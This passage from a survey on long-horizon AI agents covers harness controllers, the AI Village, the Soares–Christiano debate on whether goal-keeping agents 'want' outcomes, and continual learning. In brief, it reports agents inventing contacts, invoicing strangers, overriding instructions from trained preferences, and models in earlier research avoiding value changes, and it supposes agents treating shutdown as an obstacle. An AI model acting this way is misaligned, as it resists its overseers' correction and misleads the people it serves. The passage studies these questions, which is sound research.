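The researchers varied the controller, the part of the harness that carries out the model's requests. The standard controller does only that. A gated controller prevents the agent from finishing until the verified count reaches the target. A state-tracking controller also keeps a record of progress and acts on it. In the file tasks, it deletes repeated submissions and turns a repeated search into a request for the next page of results. In the small jobs, it directs the model back to the first unfinished job. The table gives success rates for the simpler of two agent designs and for Letta, a general memory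 system without a special controller.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files, standard | 3% | 31% | 31% |
| Files, gated | 8% | 33% | 47% |
| Files, state-tracking | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Files, Letta memory | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| Small jobs, standard or gated | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small jobs, state-tracking | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| Small jobs, Letta memory | 21% | 50% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 reached 78% on the file tasks with the other agent design, so state-tracking controllers scored between 69% and 78% on the file tasks and between 25% and 50% on the small jobs.

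With the standard controller, 88% of GPT-4.1 mini's file submissions were repeats. Preventing the agent from stopping helped little, because it usually kept repeating itself until it ran out of steps. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, deleting repeats didn't raise the success rate above the gated controller's level. Tracking which search pages the agent had seen raised the rate to 44%. The full controller reached 72% because it could also do part of the agent's job, by submitting documents that had appeared in earlier searches.

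The zeros for small jobs call for some caution. GPT-5.4 got no jobs accepted with the standard controller but averaged about seven per task with Letta. An agent with no accepted work made no progress toward its target, rather than stopping just short of it, and the harness may have been a large part of the reason.

Commercial harnesses did better but also struggled with long lists. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each completed seven of nine tasks that asked for 50 files, but only three of nine that asked for 100. Telling them to keep a checklist did not change these results. The test dates from May 2026, and models from late 2026 would probably score higher.

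### A list and a locked door

In the file tasks, GPT-4.1 mini almost never reached the target alone, so it was the controller that kept the goal. Relying on a controller needn't count against the agent, just as relying on a shared record needn't count against the Fermat agents. But someone who shops with a list has usually written it, has to remember to look at it, and can decide that it is wrong. Letta's memory is a little like that list. The state-tracking controller takes over more of the task. It removes duplicates from the agent's selection, adds items the agent looked at earlier, and prevents the agent from finishing until it has enough items.

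Which part of the system keeps count matters when the job changes, though not to a customer who only wants the files. PushBench's controllers need a verifier that can immediately accept or reject each item, and nobody has one for running a café well. A model that can use general notes is more likely to manage that kind of job. GPT-5.4 did about as well with Letta as with the special controller on the file tasks, and better with Letta on the small jobs, so stronger models seem to need less specialised help.

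### The AI Village

The AI Village gives groups of agents a shared goal, real computers, internet access and a group chat. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year, including raising money for charity and attracting readers to a newsletter. The models of spring 2025 invented contact lists, abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets, and gave up. By winter, newer models stayed on task and persisted after setbacks. This agrees with the trading experiments, though it is not a controlled comparison because both the goals and the models changed over the year.

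In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, with encouragement and help from people in the chat. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes a second attempt with newer models and no people in the chat. The agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but raised less. The organisers suggest that the lack of human help and the fading novelty of AI fundraisers were partly responsible. The agents may also have come to treat making campaign material as the goal, since finishing a video is much easier than getting a donation, but the total raised isn't enough to establish this. Similarly, AI Village summarises another project, in which agents experimented on people, as "a story of a lot of ambition and a lost experimental condition".

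Agents in the Village leave notes for later versions of themselves, including lessons and handover instructions. These notes protect the group against forgetting, but they can also go out of date or spread mistakes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes GPT-5.4's warning that a stale note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later". If one agent invents a fact, others may record it and base decisions on it. Menon and colleagues also found in the laboratory that a sound model went wrong after reading a weaker one's history.

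### Does an agent that keeps a goal want something?

In 2023 Nate Soares claimed that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same. His definition of wanting is behavioural and makes no claim about feelings. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. It would start to make sense to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

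Soares argues that long tasks in the real world are full of surprises, and that an agent that picks a new target after every surprise won't reach its original one. A successful agent therefore has to keep returning to the same target. He adds, with less argument, that this target need not be the one its developers or users intended. Evolution, for example, gave people desires that led them to have children, and people then invented contraception. An agent with an unintended target might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

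The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a model good at finding ways to achieve X may be just as good at finding ways to achieve Y, so its user can change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about dangerous AI rely on wants that people can't control or test for, and Christiano thought Soares's definition confused the two kinds of wanting. Other critics said that a system such as a corporation can pursue a long-term goal that none of its parts wants, or that a chess program plans well but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. A defender of Soares replied that people should consider the model and its harness together, because the combination may have a worrying kind of want even if the model has none.

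The experiments support the basic correlation, since newer models do better on long tasks and also resist pressure better. But the correlation is partly built into the definition, because an agent can hardly finish a long task without returning to it after interruptions. In PushBench, a fairly simple program kept a weak model working toward a target it would otherwise have missed, which also supports the point about corporations.

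The evidence on control mostly favours Christiano. The same GPT models pursued profit or low emissions as instructed, and switched when the instructions changed. The models that failed to switch were probably copying their earlier actions rather than protecting a goal of their own. The programming agents give Soares a real but mild example of a target the user didn't choose. Their preference for security came from training and outweighed their instructions under pressure, mainly when comments in the code encouraged it.

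None of these experiments gave an agent both a warning that its goal was about to change and a way to prevent the change. Arike and colleagues mention earlier research in which models sometimes tried to avoid changes to their values without being told to. Researchers could give agents that warning in tasks of different lengths. If the agents that were best at long tasks also resisted the change most often, Christiano's reply would look much weaker.

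## The proposal to learn from one continuous stream of experience

In the experiments on goals, an agent could take notes or reread its past actions, but its model's weights never changed. Some researchers think such an agent lacks an essential part of intelligence, and that a machine has to keep learning for as long as it acts. The best known of them is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning.

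### The Alberta Plan

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes a programme for building agents that learn throughout a long life. As in Legg and Hutter's model, the agent receives observations and rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It gets no prepared training data and can't see the world's internal workings.

The plan's main rule is temporal uniformity: the agent's algorithms treat all times alike. If the agent learns or plans, it does so at every step, with no period set aside for training. Language models break this rule because their developers freeze the weights after training. Sutton and colleagues describe the rule as partly a discipline they impose on themselves, and they accept that departing from it may sometimes be better.

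The world keeps changing while this agent plans, and its time steps are short, so it often has to act before it has found the best action. A policy reacts at every step, while planning runs in the background, using a learned model of the world to predict what different actions would lead to. Until planning has improved the policy, the agent can choose an action that commits it to little, as a chess player does when unsure of a more committal one. AgileThinker divided its work in a similar way, but neither of its two models learned anything lasting from the games.

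The plan has 12 steps and starts with a simple problem, predicting a number from several inputs when the right formula slowly changes. For instance, the weekday may affect a shop's sales in much the same way for years, while the effect of a competitor's prices changes every month. When it corrects its estimates of these effects, a good learner should make small changes for the weekday and large ones for the competitor's prices, and it should work out the sizes itself. The later steps add planning and combine the parts into complete agents. One of the last steps is called Oak, and according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed have since founded a company called Oak Lab.

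### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a related argument about current AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They say that human-written text contains no discoveries people haven't already made, and that developers have used up most of the text that could improve a strong model. An agent that learns from its own actions produces new data, and the data improve as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

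"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that agents learn from long streams of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice to the results. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, not from an expert who judges the advice before anyone follows it. Similarly, a person who has eaten a cake can give better feedback than one who has only read the recipe. Users would choose the goal, and another program would turn it into a combination of measurements.

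AlphaProof is good evidence for learning from experience but weak evidence for learning during use. It practised where a computer could check every result exactly, and a training phase would have worked just as well. Silver and Sutton define learning more broadly than the Alberta Plan suggests, counting adaptation within a model's context as well as changes to its weights in a footnote. An agent with frozen weights could therefore take part in their era of experience.

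Rewards from the world can also reinforce the wrong behavior. If any of the strangers the Qwen agent invoiced had paid, an agent learning from profit would have learned to send more invoices. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They answer that signs of human concern can correct the reward as the agent goes along. This works only if someone notices the problem and the agent learns from the complaint at least as quickly as it learns from profit.

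### Correcting a prediction before the outcome

An agent that waited for the final result of everything it did would learn very slowly. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton introduced in 1988, lets it learn on the way. The agent predicts how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the prediction one step later:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α [rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

V(sₜ) is the total future reward that the agent predicts from its situation at step t. The reward rₜ₊₁ arrives during the next step, and V(sₜ₊₁) is the prediction from the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the size of the correction. The error in brackets is the difference between what the agent expects now and what it expected a step ago.

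Suppose a shop's agent predicts that a new jam will earn $1,000 in 12 weeks. In the first week the jam earns $50, and the agent predicts, from its experience with other slow starters, that it will earn another $600 over the remaining 11 weeks. If γ is 1 and α is 0.1, the error is 50 + 600 − 1,000 = −350, and the agent lowers its prediction for a new jam by $35, to $965. It makes this correction 11 weeks before it knows the jam's actual total. The $600 prediction may also be wrong, but the agent will correct it in the same way as the weeks go by.

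### When the result arrives weeks later

An agent also has to work out which of its earlier actions caused a result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose a shop changes its bakery on day 1 and loses customers on day 14. The rule above passes information about the loss back only one step at a time. If the agent updates once a day and all its predictions start at zero, only the prediction for day 14 changes the first time this happens. The second time, the prediction for day 13 also changes. The prediction for day 1 stays at zero until the sequence has happened 14 times.

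The Alberta Plan's agent shortens this process with eligibility traces, fading records of recent situations. When an error occurs, the agent corrects all the recorded predictions at once, the most recent ones most strongly. But at one step per minute, two weeks is 20,160 steps. A trace that keeps 99% of its strength per step has almost vanished after eight hours. One that keeps 99.99% still has 13% of its strength after two weeks, but by then thousands of irrelevant actions have stronger traces than the change of bakery. The agent can also learn to predict over longer periods, for example by treating "order from a new bakery and wait two weeks" as a single step.

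In *Time Is All You Need*, Blight (2026) argues that no learning rule can assign credit until the agent has turned its history into a suitable summary. Blight proposes a set of fading measurements, each covering a period about 1.6 times as long as the last, so that 23 of them would span one minute to four weeks. Blight's system learned continuously with limited memory, but its main reported result is in compressing a stream of data, a very different task from running a shop.

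Language-model training has the same problem. Chen and colleagues find that a single reward at the end of a task becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by rewarding individual steps. They warn that if the same idea of progress guides both the rewards and the tests, an error in that idea may go unnoticed.

A language model can sometimes avoid the problem by reasoning. If its notes record the change of bakery and a customer complains about stale bread, it can connect the two from that one complaint. Reasoning helps less when nobody complains and sales fall by 3%.

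### Why neural networks forget

A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so learning one thing can make it worse at another. For example, a tiny network might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. With weights of 1 and 1, it correctly answers 2 to the inputs (1, 1). If it is then trained to answer 0 to the inputs (1, 0), the first weight falls to 0 and the second doesn't change, because the second input is 0. The network now gets the new example right, but its answer to (1, 1) has dropped to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would give both correct answers, but training on the new example alone can't find them.

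Researchers described this overwriting, now usually called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others showed that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks got steadily worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Continually resetting a small share of little-used units prevented the decline.

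Forgetting still affects language models. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a small model 20 invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When each fact was presented as the same statement repeated in two formats, the model ended up able to answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. When each was presented as 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences, it could answer 46%.

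A fact survived ten later lessons much better when those lessons used varied examples. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the fact's own examples were varied or repetitive. Even when the repetitively trained model got every question about a fact wrong, it typically retained 69% of the increase that training had produced in the probability it gave to the original statement. Some knowledge that looks erased may therefore remain in the model, which can no longer use it.

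Rehearsal, which mixes old material into each new lesson, also reduces forgetting. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), it raised the share of the first task that a model retained after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. But the rehearsed model recalled only 31.0% of 3,000 facts, compared with 61.2% for a model that learned them all at once. Rehearsal requires a stored copy of the old material, so an agent that learns by updating its weights may still need external memory.

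### Learning on the job

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle to using language models as employees. A new employee may be of little use at first but improves by noticing small mistakes and learning what colleagues want. Patel compared a language model to a series of saxophone students, each of whom tries once, makes a mistake and leaves. The next student gets written instructions about what went wrong, but no student learns to play from these instructions, however good they become.

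In his introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel attributes a more radical conclusion to Sutton. In Sutton's view, no amount of scaling will be enough because language models can't learn on the job, and an architecture that can will make both language models and the special training phase obsolete. Patel defended language models as a possible foundation for later systems. The complaint about the saxophone students could be right and Sutton's forecast still wrong, since developers might add continual learning to existing models.

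*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each. One is long-term memory storage, which includes remembering stories, learning a procedure and applying a user's corrections later without a reminder. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored 0% for long-term memory storage.

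In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that can't retain anything new could be generally intelligent. Such a system could still reach 90% under the original scoring. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages in which one very low score pulls down the total.

The case of Henry Molaison suggests some caution about treating memory storage as essential to intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he couldn't live independently. Severe memory loss can therefore leave a person intelligent but unable to do most jobs, which fits Patel's claim about employees better than a claim that intelligence itself requires storing memories.

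Later scores are hard to find. In August 2026, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 in a harness to do better, especially on memory, but this is an opinion, not a measurement. The score would depend on whether the harness counts as part of the system. Reynolds regards external retrieval as a way to fake persistence, but an agent that looks up a correction and applies it a month later has done what a user would want.

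### The case for notes

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can keep learning without changes to its model if its memory takes in feedback, revises strategies and resolves contradictions. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this idea with simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up later. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times and could always search the bank's policy documents.

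With memory, Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as without it when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was also shown the correct actions after each failure. With these corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The two models could also use each other's notes, whereas changes to their weights would be hard to share.

The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. More importantly, each task came up four times, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering the answer to that task. Remembering answers is useful in a bank where the same problems recur, but it is closer to storing facts than to learning a general skill.

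A simpler method can also compete with elaborate notes. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of related tasks, such as answering 40 questions about a database with confusing column names. Halfway through the questions, the tables changed, so some of what the agent had learned became wrong. To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each agent with and without its earlier experience. An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 25%.

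The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history but only 8.6% with a system that maintained a playbook. Agents often repeated early mistakes despite feedback or drew overly general lessons. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also found that keeping the context worked about as well on average as writing down skills. But these series were short, and a history of several months would not fit in the context window.

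### Facts and skills

The main objection to notes is that they suit facts better than skills. Molaison's case shows the difference, because over several days he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he never remembered practising. An agent with a notebook, by contrast, can read about every earlier attempt, but without its notes it is no better than on its first day.

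*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) calls such an agent a frozen novice. It cites research on physics students in which novices sorted problems by appearance, for instance grouping all those with a slope, while experts sorted them by the principle needed to solve them. Experts have reorganised their knowledge as well as added to it.

They also give a mathematical argument about combining ideas. Suppose a company has 100 rules of its own, and each task requires combining two of them. There are N = 4,950 pairs. If the agent has stored examples of n pairs and gets a share a of the others right by reasoning, its overall accuracy is at most

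n/N + (1 − n/N) a

If a is 60%, the agent has to store at least 3,713 pairs to reach 90%. A learner that discovers the underlying pattern may need far fewer examples, because the number depends on how complicated the pattern is.

The argument doesn't establish whether an agent with notes can also discover the pattern. If it can, it may write the pattern down once and handle new pairs correctly. Then *a* rises to 90% or more and, as Xu and colleagues say, the limit disappears. Notes should therefore work well for skills that the model can express in words or code, such as handling a disputed card payment, but badly for skills like breath control on a saxophone, and perhaps for judging whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

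Agents are not yet very good at writing down what they have learned. *SoK* (2026) reports that curated written skills improved agents' results, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered performance by 1.3 percentage points. Notes can also interfere with each other. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a rule learned from one kind of programming error can end up in the prompt for an unrelated kind.

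### Notes and weight updates compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches on a small model, Qwen3-8B. The model first learned three subjects in turn: tool use, financial question answering and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's prompt, raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after GEPA adapted the prompt to biology. SDFT, which changes the weights while pulling the model toward its own earlier answers, was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting level.

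The order reversed in a test with changing facts, which used four monthly copies of Wikipedia to check whether the model could learn what was new and leave the rest alone. GEPA learned the most new facts but did some damage to the model's knowledge of unchanged ones. SDFT did more damage, and its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning handled this mix of changed and unchanged facts best, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where luck often decides whether a prediction earns a reward. The real-world rewards that Silver and Sutton rely on often depend on luck in the same way.

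The last test used chains of actions in an email program, where each action depended on the one before. A playbook raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Changing the small model's weights raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%, but it was trained to copy a stronger agent's successful runs, so it wasn't learning from its own experience. Both methods had almost stopped working by ten steps.

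These results probably understate what notes can do for the best models, because stronger models can write better notes and use them better. Asawa and colleagues tested stronger models but no weight updates, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has compared notes with weight updates on a leading model with equal computing power. Some researchers are trying to combine the two. *RPMem* (2026) stores what a model learns about a user as parameters that carry over between sessions. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 25 percentage points.

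### What current products do

Current products rely on notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes how Claude Cowork and Codex use fixed procedures to store memories and skills, though the agent can choose what to keep within them. The exam has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Later levels build on earlier ones, for example by relying on a colleague's preferences or a file from a previous assignment.

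The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. These figures understate its ability, because the levels it never reached after a failure also count as failed. Of the levels it reached, it passed 286 and failed 92, a success rate of about 76%. Feedback and the second attempt added a median of only 5.3 percentage points across the systems.

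Companies have practical reasons to keep the weights frozen. Tablan and colleagues mention the cost of training, the risk of forgetting, and the need to re-evaluate a model's safety after every update. If every customer's agent changed its weights every day, as the Alberta Plan's rule would require, the results of a safety test on the original model would soon no longer apply to any of the agents in use. An owner can also read and delete a note, though an attacker who gets a false instruction into the notes can influence later sessions.
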